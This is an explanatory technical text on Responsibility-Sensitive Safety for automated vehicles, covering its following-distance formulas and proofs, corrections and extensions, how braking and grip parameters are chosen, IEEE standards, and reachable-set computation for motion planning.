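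The proof does not restrict how the car drives while the gap is safe, so it works with any planning software. It requires the gap to shrink gradually, so that the response can begin as soon as the gap reaches the required distance. The gap always shrinks gradually on a single-lane road. On a motorway, another car can cut in and reduce the gap from 60 m to 10 m at once, so RSS also needs rules about sideways movement.

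### Checking one vehicle at a time

A car in traffic has to keep a safe distance from many vehicles at once. RSS checks each vehicle separately, and each check sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration. A car that obeys the lowest limit obeys them all. Doubling the number of other road users from ten to twenty doubles the number of checks, whereas the number of possible route combinations at a junction would rise from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion.

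Checking each vehicle separately works only because the required responses never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how a seemingly sensible extra rule could easily change this, using the example of requiring the ego vehicle to speed up slightly when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead braked at the same moment, the ego vehicle would have to accelerate and brake at once. The software would then have to consider all the vehicles together to resolve such conflicts, and the proof would need a different method.

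One objection is that separate checks ignore crashes between other vehicles. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined RSS using deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions. In their example, a car keeps braking, which makes the car behind it brake too, until a third car runs into the second. RSS does not hold the first car responsible, because it is not in the collision. In their logic, a car facilitates a crash if it could refrain from doing so and deliberately doesn't. They conclude that RSS in effect permits cars to facilitate accidents.

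The first car's braking made a crash more likely, even though the third driver was at fault under RSS. No collision can happen if everyone obeys the RSS rules, so the third driver must have been following too closely. Human drivers often do this, as the recorded merging scenes showed.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticises how RSS assigns responsibility when a car departs from the proper response and someone else benefits. For example, a car that speeds up when it should brake has broken the rule, even if this gives a skidding lorry behind it room to stop and may prevent a crash.

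### Sideways movement, oncoming traffic and junctions

The safe sideways distance in RSS is the smallest gap that would still leave a small margin if both cars steered towards each other during the response time and then braked their sideways movement. Cars always wander slightly within their lanes, so RSS excludes sideways movement below a set tolerance. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration and braking of 1 m/s², and a margin of 0.1 m, two cars driving straight ahead need 0.6 m between them. If one of them is already drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.2 m.

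A situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthways and sideways, because they cannot collide otherwise. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this condition. The proper response depends on which distance became too small last. For cars travelling one behind the other, it is the lengthways distance, so the follower must brake. For cars travelling side by side, it is the sideways distance, so they must stop moving towards each other. A driver who cuts in too close must therefore stop the sideways movement, and the driver staying in lane has no basic duty to brake.

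The fifth rule adds such a duty. If the other driver ignores the proper response, the ego vehicle predicts that car's path by assuming it keeps its present acceleration. The ego vehicle then looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the car, ends the dangerous situation, and starts within the limits set by every other vehicle nearby. It must carry out such a manoeuvre if one exists, but RSS does not guarantee that one will.

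Oncoming cars need a far larger gap than cars travelling in the same direction, because the gap must cover both cars' braking distances. If both cars travel at 25 m/s and have the follower's parameter values from the earlier example, the required gap is about 145 m. RSS also lets the car on the correct side of the road brake more gently than the one on the wrong side.

On a bend, RSS measures distances along and across the lane, so the mathematics is the same as on a straight road. This breaks down at a junction, where the roads point in different directions. Measured from the main road, a car approaching on a side road is moving sideways very fast, and traffic on the main road would have to slow down for every car approaching a stop sign. RSS therefore gives one route priority. Two cars on crossing routes are at a safe distance if any of these is true:

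- each car without priority can still stop before entering the other's route,
- one car is ahead and the other can stop behind it, or
- the cars cannot reach any shared point at the same time.

A green light gives a route priority, but a car that has room to stop must still brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. If a pedestrian walks out too close for the car to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible, so the car may approach at normal speed.

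Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the right-of-way rule hard to state precisely. They first required every car not to proceed unless all the others had given way. But a car that slides into the junction on a wet road can't avoid proceeding, so it could meet this obligation only by making the others give way, which it has no power to do. They instead required each car to stay out unless it has been granted right of way. Since every car could obey that by waiting forever, they also required the group as a whole to let someone go. They left out the rules on visibility and preventing accidents because they considered them too vague to formalize.

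The proof becomes less complete as the road becomes more complicated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen on a multi-lane road if everyone makes the basic proper response. They say the same induction works for junctions, but they do not write it out. When another car's route is unclear, the ego vehicle has to satisfy the conditions for every route that car might take. In a car park there may be no routes, so RSS replaces distances with sets of curved paths that each vehicle could follow. Hidden road users are harder still, because the ego vehicle cannot check its distance to a car it doesn't know about. If it assumed the worst about every hidden spot, it would drive far too cautiously, so RSS needs further assumptions about what could be there.

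### A collision in the middle of braking

The formula for the following distance assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this condition in their proof but omit it when they state the formula. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that without it, a follower with better brakes can hit the leader while both are still moving, even though the calculated stopping points put the follower behind the leader. The formula doesn't rule out this crash because it compares only the stopping points.

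Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s and the follower again accelerates at 0.3 g during its 0.5-second response time, but then brakes at 0.9 g while the leader brakes at only 0.6 g. The follower would need 52.6 m to stop and the leader 53.1 m, so the original formula gives a required gap of zero. But when the follower starts braking, it is 4.4 m/s faster than the leader. By the time it matches the leader's speed 1.5 seconds later, it has gained a total of 4.4 m, so the cars would have collided if the initial gap was 2 m.

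Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by also calculating how much the gap shrinks before the speeds match. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two speeds when the follower starts braking:

$$\Delta = v_r - v_f + (a_{\max,\text{accel}} + a_{\max,\text{brake}})\,\rho .$$

Their expression then simplifies to

$$d_{\text{mid}} = (v_r - v_f)\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{\max,\text{accel}} + a_{\max,\text{brake}})\,\rho^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{2\,(a_{\min,\text{brake}} - a_{\max,\text{brake}})},$$

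and the required gap is the larger of $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\text{mid}}$. The correction applies when the follower has the better brakes and is faster than the leader at the end of its response time. In the example, it raises the required gap from zero to 4.4 m. If the leader stops before the speeds match, the gap shrinks all the way to the end, and the original formula is enough.

The correction does not affect the induction, which requires only a distance from which the proper response avoids a collision, and the corrected formula provides one. The correction is unnecessary if the leader is always assumed to be able to brake harder than the ego vehicle. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver, so a robotic car behind a lorry with poor brakes could fall outside the original proof.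 When Hasuo set out the proof again in 2022, he stated the condition explicitly and called it crucial.

### From one rule to a set of rules

Hasuo also considers how to prove a whole trip safe using many such rules. He shows that a car has no collision if, at every moment, either the condition of some rule is true or the car is carrying out a rule's response that it began while that rule's condition was true. Each rule covers one kind of situation, such as following or merging, and the proof is incomplete if no rule covers some moment of the trip. Covering every moment is difficult because there are a huge number of situations, and even the simplest takes a careful argument.

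Whoever writes a rule must also show that the response it prescribes is responsible, because the proofs for other vehicles assume this. For example, a proof of a merging rule may assume that other drivers will not cut in recklessly, so the merging car must not do so either. Hasuo can argue only informally that a response is responsible, since the five rules are themselves informal.

He sees the rules as lasting assets, because a proven rule stays proven and the collection can only grow. That is true mathematically, but the existing proofs were written by hand, and he warns that proofs for complex situations are likely to contain human errors. It took two years for someone to point out the missing condition in the simplest rule. This is a good reason to check the proofs by machine before relying on them for decades.

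Avoiding collisions is also not enough for a car that has to get somewhere. Suppose a car must pull over and stop at a certain point on the hard shoulder, two lanes away. If it thinks only about the car ahead, it may never find a gap in the next lane. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an extension called goal-aware RSS, whose rules guarantee that the car reaches its goal as well as that it stays safe. The proofs use a logic called dFHL, which extends a standard method for proving computer programs correct. Its basic statement has the form

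$$[P]\;\alpha\;[Q] : S,$$

which means that if $P$ is true when the car starts manoeuvre $\alpha$, the manoeuvre finishes, $Q$ is true at the end, and $S$ holds throughout. Here $P$ is the condition, $\alpha$ the response, $Q$ the goal and $S$ the absence of collisions.

Engineers can join such statements when one manoeuvre ends in the state that the next one requires. For the pull-over, they divide the task into preparing to merge, two lane changes and the final stop, then work backwards. To stop at the target, the car must be at least its braking distance away, so the goal of the preceding lane change includes leaving that distance. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to junctions. Dividing long manoeuvres into steps makes them easier to handle, but someone still has to derive and prove a rule for each scenario.

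A correct rule can still fail if the software applies it too late. In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) modelled a controller that handles parts of the pull-over scenario and hands over to a simpler backup controller when necessary. They used Event-B, in which engineers start with a rough model and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version still meets the earlier requirements. Their first model describes only the car's position and speed, the second adds the switch between controllers, and the third adds the backup's exact movements.

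Trying to complete the proof showed the researchers when the switch has to happen. The normal controller may keep control only if the condition would still hold after two more control cycles of full acceleration. Checking only one cycle ahead would be too late, because the switch takes effect a cycle later. The software generated the statements to prove, but the researchers had to complete every proof by hand because the automatic tools could not handle real numbers in this setting. They also assumed that the sensors make no errors and that the other cars keep a constant speed, so this proof covers less varied traffic than the original following rule, which allows the car in front to brake at any time.

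### Gentler braking and shorter gaps

*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenarios, treats the RSS distances as deliberately conservative. Conservative distances suit a car on the road but are less useful for finding crashes that a better driver could have avoided, so ScenePilot calculates distances from the vehicles' physical limits. Because a car that used those distances in traffic would have little margin for error, other researchers have looked for ways to relax the RSS rule while keeping a proof of safety.

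One way is to change how the car brakes. The original response applies the full braking rate at once, which would jolt the passengers and could surprise the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues generalised the rule in 2018 to cover any fixed pattern of braking, including one that builds up steadily. The same induction works, with a new stopping distance in the formula. Braking gradually requires a longer gap because the car travels further before it stops. A car at 25 m/s stops in 53 m if it brakes at 0.6 g from the start, but in 65 m if it takes one second to build up to 0.6 g.

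Swerving can shorten the gap a car needs to leave. At higher speeds, a car may be able to steer around an obstacle when it is already too close to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed while the time needed to change lanes grows much less. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) added swerving to RSS as a permitted response in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*. The original proof treats each car as a point that can move sideways without turning. They used a model in which the car has to steer, and enlarged its outline to allow for the space it takes up as it rotates. When they compared the swerves with a more detailed model that includes tyre grip, the simpler model estimated the required distance accurately as long as sideways acceleration stayed limited.

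If each car may either brake or swerve, there are four combinations to check. De Iaco and colleagues calculate a distance that is safe in all four. At higher speeds, it is shorter than the distance for braking alone. They prove that no collisions happen if every vehicle keeps to this distance and follows the rest of RSS. But they assume that no car brakes and swerves at the same time, and that a car which has moved far enough into the next lane does not return. A driver who brakes hard while steering around an obstacle violates the first assumption. The swerve also needs an empty lane or hard shoulder, so a gap that was long enough can become too short when another vehicle pulls alongside.

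## Choosing the values that the proof assumes

The RSS proof holds for any values of braking, acceleration and response time, so it can't be used to choose them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values. They add that the limit on the leader's braking can be how hard a driver may reasonably brake, and need not be a physical limit. Under RSS, a driver who brakes harder than this in a dangerous situation becomes responsible for any crash that follows. A regulator can set that limit, but the grip of the ego vehicle's tyres on a wet bend depends on physical conditions, and a car that overestimates its grip may hit the one in front, whoever is responsible under the rules.

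### What one following distance depends on

The formula for the following distance uses two speeds, a response time, a limit on the follower's acceleration and two braking rates. Each braking rate depends on many things. Koopman and colleagues note that the leader may brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres, its tyre pressure is low, or its driver has strong legs. Manufacturers do not design most cars to brake harder than 1 g, but some on public roads probably can. The ego vehicle may brake less hard than expected if its brakes are hot, wet or worn, if its tyres are cold or have little tread, or if its anti-lock and stability systems interact badly.

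The ego vehicle can find out some of these things while driving, but not all of them:

| Quantity | What the ego vehicle can know |
|---|---|
| Its own speed | Measures it directly |
| The gap and the leader's speed | Measures both, with some error |
| Its own response time | Engineers can measure it in advance |
| Its own acceleration while responding | Software can limit it |
| Slope and curvature of the road | Reads them from a map or motion sensors |
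| Condition of its brakes and tyres | Learns part of it from occasional test braking |
| Tyre grip on the road ahead | Estimates it from images or weather data |
| The leader's hardest braking | Cannot measure it |

Engineers express tyre grip as a coefficient of friction, $\mu$, which is the largest force the tyres can exert along the road divided by the force pressing them onto it. On a flat, straight road, a car can brake at up to $\mu g$. The simulations in *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) use a $\mu$ of 0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow.

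A downhill slope reduces braking in two ways, as Koopman and colleagues explain. The car presses less firmly on the road, and gravity pulls it forwards. If the road slopes down at an angle $\theta$, the hardest possible braking is

$$a = g\,(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta).$$

On a road that drops one metre in every ten, the braking limit on a dry surface falls slightly, from 0.8 g to 0.7 g. On snow it halves, from 0.2 g to 0.1 g. On ice with $\mu = 0.1$ it falls to zero, so the car cannot stop.

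Bends also use up grip, because the tyres have to turn the car as well as slow it. Yang and colleagues express this as

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g,$$

where $a_x$ is the braking rate and $a_y$ the sideways acceleration. A car going round a bend of radius 125 m at 20 m/s needs 3.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. On a dry road, that lowers its hardest braking only from 7.8 to 7.2 m/s². On a wet road, it lowers it from 3.9 to 2.3 m/s², so a braking figure measured on a straight wet road would be about 70% too high for the bend.

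Grip is also hard to measure early enough. According to Yang and colleagues, methods that infer it from wheel slip and from how the car turns are accurate only once the tyres are working hard, and these methods estimate grip on the surface the car is already on. Even a correct average grip for the road may mislead. Koopman and colleagues imagine a lead vehicle braking in a tyre track cleared of snow while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, brakes on ice.

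### How much the required gap varies

Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap for 42 combinations of braking limits. The speed, response time and acceleration are those of the earlier worked example (25 m/s, 0.5 seconds and 0.3 g). Each figure assumes the worst values in its range, so the leader brakes as hard as the range allows and the follower as gently. These are some of the results, in metres:

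| Leader's hardest braking | Follower 0.05–0.1 g | Follower 0.1–0.3 g | Follower 0.3–0.4 g | Follower 0.6–1.0 g | Follower over 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 | 263.8 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 674.1 | 316.9 | 78.8 | 19.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 338.2 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| Over 1 g | 727.2 | 370.0 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

The speeds and the response time are the same throughout, yet the gap runs from 1.4 m to 727 m.

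The bottom row sets no upper limit on the leader's braking. The leader's braking distance then drops out of the RSS formula, and the required gap is the follower's whole stopping distance, including the distance it covers while responding. For a follower that can brake at 0.6 g, an extra 32 m of gap removes the need to assume anything about the leader's brakes. It would also cover one event that Koopman and colleagues list as breaking the assumed limit, in which the leader hits a boulder that falls onto the road, provided the impact does not throw the leader backwards. The proof must still assume a minimum for the follower's own braking, because the required gap grows without limit as $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ approaches zero.

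A designer who wanted one value for all weather conditions would have to use the left-hand column. At 25 m/s, a lane of 5 m long cars with gaps of 727 m carries about 120 cars an hour, compared with almost 2,000 with gaps of 40.5 m. Even 727 m isn't enough on some roads. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley where the lead car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back into the ego vehicle, which cannot stop either.

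Suppose the designer instead chooses values that suit most days, so the ego vehicle keeps a gap of 40.5 m. If worn tyres and a wet road limit its braking to 0.3 g, it needs a gap of 100 m, about 60 m more than it has, and the proof no longer applies.

A compromise would be to use a probability distribution for each quantity, or pick a "worst" value that traffic rarely exceeds. Koopman and colleagues reject both, arguing that putting distributions through the equations could lose much of the benefit of having a proof, and that a bound which holds only with some probability hides the problem.

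### What the IEEE standards require

IEEE, an international engineering association that writes technical standards, has produced a common list of assumptions. IEEE's *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), numbered 2846-2022, sets out for a series of traffic scenarios the behaviours of other road users that developers must consider. The behaviours have to be reasonably foreseeable. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the standard to four scenarios. Each assumption takes the form of a bound on some quantity of motion:

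- When the ego vehicle follows another road user, the only bound it needs is that road user's hardest braking.
- When another vehicle is also behind it, it needs that vehicle's greatest acceleration and gentlest braking.
- When it drives beside someone, it needs their sideways speed, acceleration and braking, their heading, and how far they wander within their lane.
- When a pedestrian or cyclist crosses the road away from a crossing, it needs nine bounds, including how fast they can turn.

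The standard requires developers to consider the hardest braking of the car ahead, but lets them choose the value. If one developer assumes 6 m/s² and another assumes 10 m/s², the first developer's car would follow 21 m closer at 25 m/s.

A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025), numbered 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing the values. It covers how to identify which scenario applies, update the assumptions as the scene changes, and check the chosen values by examining how the safety model behaves with them. An amendment to the original standard, 2846a-2025, adds more scenarios and more kinds of road user. According to its May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) was selling the approved draft and planned to issue the formal version that summer. IEEE's catalogue still lists the amendment as an approved draft.

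According to the IEEE working group's web page, the original standard and the amendment both exclude errors in perception and prediction. A car could assume a suitable limit for how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, measure a 35 m gap as 45 m, and still comply. None of the three documents guarantees the safety of the whole system.

The working group also differs from the regulators that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind. According to IEEE, its eight voting members are companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora. Government agencies sometimes attend as observers.

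### Bounds taken from recorded traffic

Recorded traffic is one possible source of the missing numbers. Certad and colleagues used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings contain 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A program treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, found every moment that matched one of the four scenarios, and stored how the other road users moved. The researchers then took the largest value in each category as the bound.

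The hardest braking by a vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle in 328 cases was 2.01 m/s². Ordinary cars can brake several times harder. The figure describes how hard drivers had to brake on a quiet campus, and probably none of them faced an emergency during the recording.

The difference greatly affects the formula's result. Suppose both cars travel at 13.9 m/s, the campus speed limit. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s².

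| Assumed limit on the leader's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 2.01 m/s², from the recordings | 1.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 13.6 m |

The first figure uses the formula corrected for collisions in mid-braking, since the uncorrected one gives zero. If the follower kept a gap of 1.0 m and the leader braked at 8 m/s², they would collide after 0.45 seconds, before the follower began to brake. The follower would then be moving 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) faster than the leader.

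Recording more traffic would improve the bound only slowly. If the next case comes from the same kind of traffic as the first 328, the chance that it is more extreme than all of them is 1 in 329. For a self-driving car that met 329 such cases a week, the bound would be broken about once a week on average. Bounds for small categories are less reliable. The same study gives a braking bound of 1.94 m/s² for motorcycles from 17 cases and 0.95 m/s² for pedestrians from three, and Certad and colleagues warn that the pedestrian figure may not be representative.

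They intended the values partly as starting conditions for tests, and typical behaviour is useful for that purpose. They also offered the values to designers setting a system's operating limits, which is harder to justify. They define a reasonably foreseeable behaviour as one that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² fits that definition even though nobody braked that hard on the campus that week.

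The same problem could affect larger datasets. The Institute of Automated Mobility in Arizona is looking for parameter values in existing recordings of US driving, and its *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes the aim as finding the best representative values. Representative values are sensible for scoring how safely a car drives, but a proof needs values that other drivers almost never exceed. Even a very large dataset of ordinary driving contains few examples near those limits.

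### Values that let traffic flow

Researchers have also calibrated RSS by choosing values that make the car keep its distance without holding up the traffic behind it. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi et al., 2024) reviews several attempts. Naumann et al. and Königshof et al. chose values for the lengthways and sideways distances using highD, a set of recordings from German motorways. Xu et al. calibrated the model for drivers cutting in. Yang et al. conclude from such studies that values matching average human driving may be too lax for bad weather and too cautious for good weather.

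Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS program, starts from a rule of thumb in German driving schools that puts gentle braking at 4 m/s² and hard braking at 8 m/s². It assumes a response time of two seconds for human drivers and one second for the ego vehicle, and a maximum acceleration of 3.5 m/s². Intel offers these values as suggestions and acknowledges that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s².

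The table applies the RSS formula to two cars at 50 km/h with braking limits of 4 and 8 m/s². The last column gives the number of cars that one lane can carry if every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Assumption about the follower | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Responds in 2 s, may accelerate at 4 m/s² | 84 m | 560 |
| Responds in 1 s, may accelerate at 3.5 m/s² | 41 m | 1,080 |
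| Responds in 1 s, never exceeds the speed limit | 26 m | 1,620 |

German drivers customarily leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, or 25 m at 50 km/h. With Intel's starting values, the car would need a 41 m gap at that speed, and other drivers would keep moving into it. The third row follows Intel's suggestion to assume that a car accelerates only up to the speed limit. A car already at the limit is then assumed not to speed up while it responds, and the required gap falls almost to the customary one.

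This saving weakens the proof very little, because the ego vehicle's software can enforce the speed limit and so make the assumption true. Intel rejected a bolder version, which would let the software leave out the acceleration term when it does not plan to accelerate, because the car may still speed up, for example on a downhill road. Lin and colleagues describe a similar modification by Hassanin and others, which replaces the greatest possible acceleration with the car's acceleration a moment earlier and adds a fixed gap for when the cars are standing still.

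The leader's braking limit is different, because the ego vehicle cannot enforce it. Raising the assumed limit from 8 to 12 m/s² adds only 4 m to the gap at 50 km/h, but 27 m at 130 km/h. Allowing for the best brakes would therefore have little effect in town, but on a motorway the longer gap would noticeably reduce the number of cars a lane can carry.

Intel chose its limits for sideways movement by working backwards from the need for cars in adjacent lanes to pass each other. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane has half a metre on each side. If each car may accelerate sideways for two seconds before it responds, and then brakes sideways at the same rate, that rate has to be below 0.1 m/s² for the cars to pass. A lane change at that rate would take almost eight seconds. Intel therefore allows sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and requires sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², which takes up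 exactly the half metre available.

These numbers make passing possible, but that doesn't show that drivers obey them. On the Aachen campus, Certad and colleagues recorded sideways accelerations of up to 1.18 m/s² by oncoming vehicles, almost six times Intel's limit. The vehicles cannot have accelerated this hard for long, since their sideways speed never exceeded 0.31 m/s, which is less than the 0.4 m/s that Intel's assumption allows for. A driver who swerves in an emergency could exceed both the assumed acceleration and the assumed speed.

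### Dividing the domain into small regions

Because no single set of values works everywhere, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small regions, called micro-ODDs, each with its own bounds. One might cover flat, dry dual carriageways at 54 to 56 mph, and another icy hills. Engineers prove the car safe in each region using only that region's worst-case values. While the car drives, software estimates the conditions and selects the region that matches them.

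In the braking table, each cell is one such region. On a dry road, the car can use the cell that requires a gap of 40.5 m, and it needs the cells with gaps of hundreds of metres only on ice. Koopman and colleagues suggest making a new region only if it shortens the gap in a common situation and the car can tell when it is in that region. Rare situations can share large, cautious regions. For example, a car that finds patches of ice on a hill should drive slowly whatever the exact gradient. If the car leaves the domain, a defensive region would usually bring it to a stop.

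A region can also record what is likely to happen. If a ball rolls into the street, the software can switch to a region in which a child is likely to follow it. Developers could begin with a car that drives below 20 km/h in most circumstances, then add faster regions one at a time as they prove and test them.

The number of regions grows quickly. Five levels of grip, four of brake condition, four of slope, four of curvature and three of visibility make 960 regions. Distinguishing between cars, lorries and motorcycles ahead makes 2,880. Speed need not add more, because the car measures its speed and can put it straight into the formula. Each region needs evidence that its bounds hold. Koopman and colleagues would also like to test the worst case of each region physically, which would take almost eight years at one test a day. Merging the rare regions reduces the work, but each merged region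 has to use the worst values of all its parts, so the car drives more cautiously there.

Moving between regions is a separate difficulty. Suppose the car is 40.5 m behind the leader, travelling at 25 m/s on a dry road, when it reaches ice, where it can brake at only 0.1 g. If the leader can still brake at 1 g, the required gap rises to 338 m. The RSS proof starts from a safe gap, so it doesn't apply to a car that enters the new region almost 300 m too close. A gap of 40.5 m would be enough on the ice only if both cars had slowed to about 26 km/h by the time they reached it. Koopman and colleagues recommend changing region early, for instance before a bridge in near-freezing weather. This works when a map or forecast gives warning, but not for an unexpected hazard such as a lorry's spilled load round the next corner.

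The remaining risk is that the car selects the wrong region. Koopman and colleagues accept that their method does not remove uncertainty. It separates safety within a region, which engineers can prove, from whether the car is in that region, which they can only estimate. This helps engineers see what to measure. Selecting the ice region on a dry road wastes time, but a car that selects the dry region on ice has no guarantee. A single accuracy figure for the selection software counts these two mistakes equally. Koopman and colleagues suggest combining prior expectations with new observations to choose the region, and leave the mathematics to future work.

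### Reading the values from the scene

A driver who sees snow ahead slows down before reaching it. Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce this with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and street lighting in an image from the front camera. A table converts the surface label into a coefficient of friction and the other labels into a visibility score between zero and one. Both values go into an RSS-style formula, where lower friction reduces the car's assumed braking and poor visibility adds a margin to the gap. A separate controller drives within these limits, updating its commands 20 times a second.

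In this design, the network selects only the values, and the formula still determines the distance. The leader's braking limit is the same for every surface label, which is cautious because the leader may have better tyres or a cleaner strip of road.

The researchers tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the hardest test, the leader braked to a stop on a dry road, on a wet road in heavy rain at night, or on snow at night. The adaptive controller completed all 54 runs. The same controller with its values fixed for a clear day and a dry road completed 44. Nine of its ten failures were on snow, where it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and left the lane.

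Adapting the values had almost no downside in good conditions. When following a car at constant speed on a clear day, both versions kept an average gap of about 24 m. On an unlit road at night, the adaptive version increased its gap to 48 m. On snow with no car ahead, it slowed to an average of 44 km/h and stayed in its lane on every run, while the fixed version left the lane on two-thirds of its runs.

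If the network kept reporting a dry road and clear visibility on snow, the adaptive car would have the same limits as the fixed version, which failed half its snow runs in the braking test. After training on 8,448 labelled simulator images, the network got all four labels right in 98.3% of test images, up from 42.5%. It got the road surface right in 99.4%. At one reading every two seconds, an error rate of 0.6% still means about ten wrong surface labels an hour, though some, such as "wet" for a dry road, only make the car more cautious.

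Delay matters too, because at 25 m/s the car travels 50 m between readings and another 30 m while the network processes each image. The camera looks ahead, which makes up for some of this, but the car could still reach a patch of ice hidden by a bend or a lorry before the network labels it.

The simulator also makes the task easier than real driving. Its roads have only the three surfaces that the network can classify, and the researchers matched the friction table to the simulator's friction settings. Real roads have black ice, wet leaves and gravel, and the same snow gives different grip to new and worn tyres. The network has no label for ice, so the closest label for an icy road would be "snow" or, if the ice looked like water, "wet". If the formula used $\mu = 0.4$ when the true value was 0.1, the assumed braking would be four times the braking actually available. Yang and colleagues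 acknowledge that the friction values need checking on real surfaces and that the system would have to work with real images.

*SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) feeds RSS distances into a neural network that predicts where other vehicles will go. An unsuitable braking value may make the prediction less accurate, but no proof depends on that value. When a car uses the same value to calculate its minimum following distance, an error in the value directly changes that distance.

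*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) applies the idea to racing cars that a person and a computer control together. Its software corrects unsafe commands using limits that depend on the shape of the track and the tyre grip. One learned model covers the full range of conditions, so engineers do not need to build a separate one for each region. The car still has to supply the grip value, and in the rain the tyres may not be able to deliver a correction calculated for dry tarmac.

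## Computing where other road users could be

Each RSS rule covers one kind of encounter. At a junction, an oncoming car may turn or go straight, a cyclist may stop, and a pedestrian may step off the kerb. Nobody has written a proven rule for every such combination. A more general method is to compute everywhere each road user could reach in the next few seconds and keep the ego vehicle out of those places.

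The software repeats this calculation for each new situation while the car drives. Krasowski (2024) explains in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that checking everything in advance would mean working out every traffic situation that could occur. Engineers would also have to repeat the check each time they changed the driving policy.

### From motion limits to occupied road

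The reachable set of a road user contains all the states it could be in at a given time under stated limits on its motion. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the road user's position and speed, with margins of error.
2. Set limits on its acceleration and speed, and mark the parts of the road it may use.
3. For each short time interval, compute every position it could reach, and add its length and width.
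4. Accept a plan for the ego vehicle only if the plan stays out of all the occupied areas in every interval and ends in a safe stop.

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) takes the limits on other road users' motion partly from physics and partly from the Vienna Convention. He assumes that other vehicles never reverse, change only into lanes with the same direction of travel, and keep a safe distance behind the ego vehicle. They may break the speed limit, but only by a fixed factor. Pedestrians have a maximum speed and cross the road roughly at right angles. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the software drops that rule for them and computes a larger set of positions they could reach.

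Computing the exact reachable set of a vehicle usually takes too long. Pek therefore uses an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. He replaces the vehicle with a simple moving point that can do everything the vehicle can do and more. A plan that avoids the larger set also avoids the exact one, but the software rejects some safe plans.

Traffic rules make the sets smaller, but how much smaller depends on how software applies them. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives an example with a no-overtaking sign. The naive approach computes the whole reachable set and then removes the places where a car may not be. This can leave legal stretches of road that the car could reach only by overtaking illegally. Checking the car's whole movement against the rule gives a smaller region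 that still contains all legal behaviour.

### An example in one lane

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 12 m/s, 30 m behind another car, which is 5 m long and travels at 10 m/s. The other car can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and never exceeds 16.7 m/s, which is 20% above a limit of 50 km/h. The table gives distances from the initial position of the ego vehicle's front bumper.

| Time interval | Road the other car could occupy | Length of that stretch | Ego vehicle's front bumper at the end, at constant speed |
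|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 s | 30.0 to 47.5 m | 17.5 m | 12 m |
| 1–2 s | 37.5 to 63.9 m | 26.4 m | 24 m |
| 2–3 s | 40.0 to 80.6 m | 40.6 m | 36 m |

If the other car brakes as hard as it can, it stops after two seconds with its rear bumper at 40 m. A plan to hold 12 m/s for three seconds keeps the ego vehicle out of the occupied stretch but leaves it 4 m from the 40 m mark, and it needs 18 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The software rejects the plan for not ending in a safe stop.

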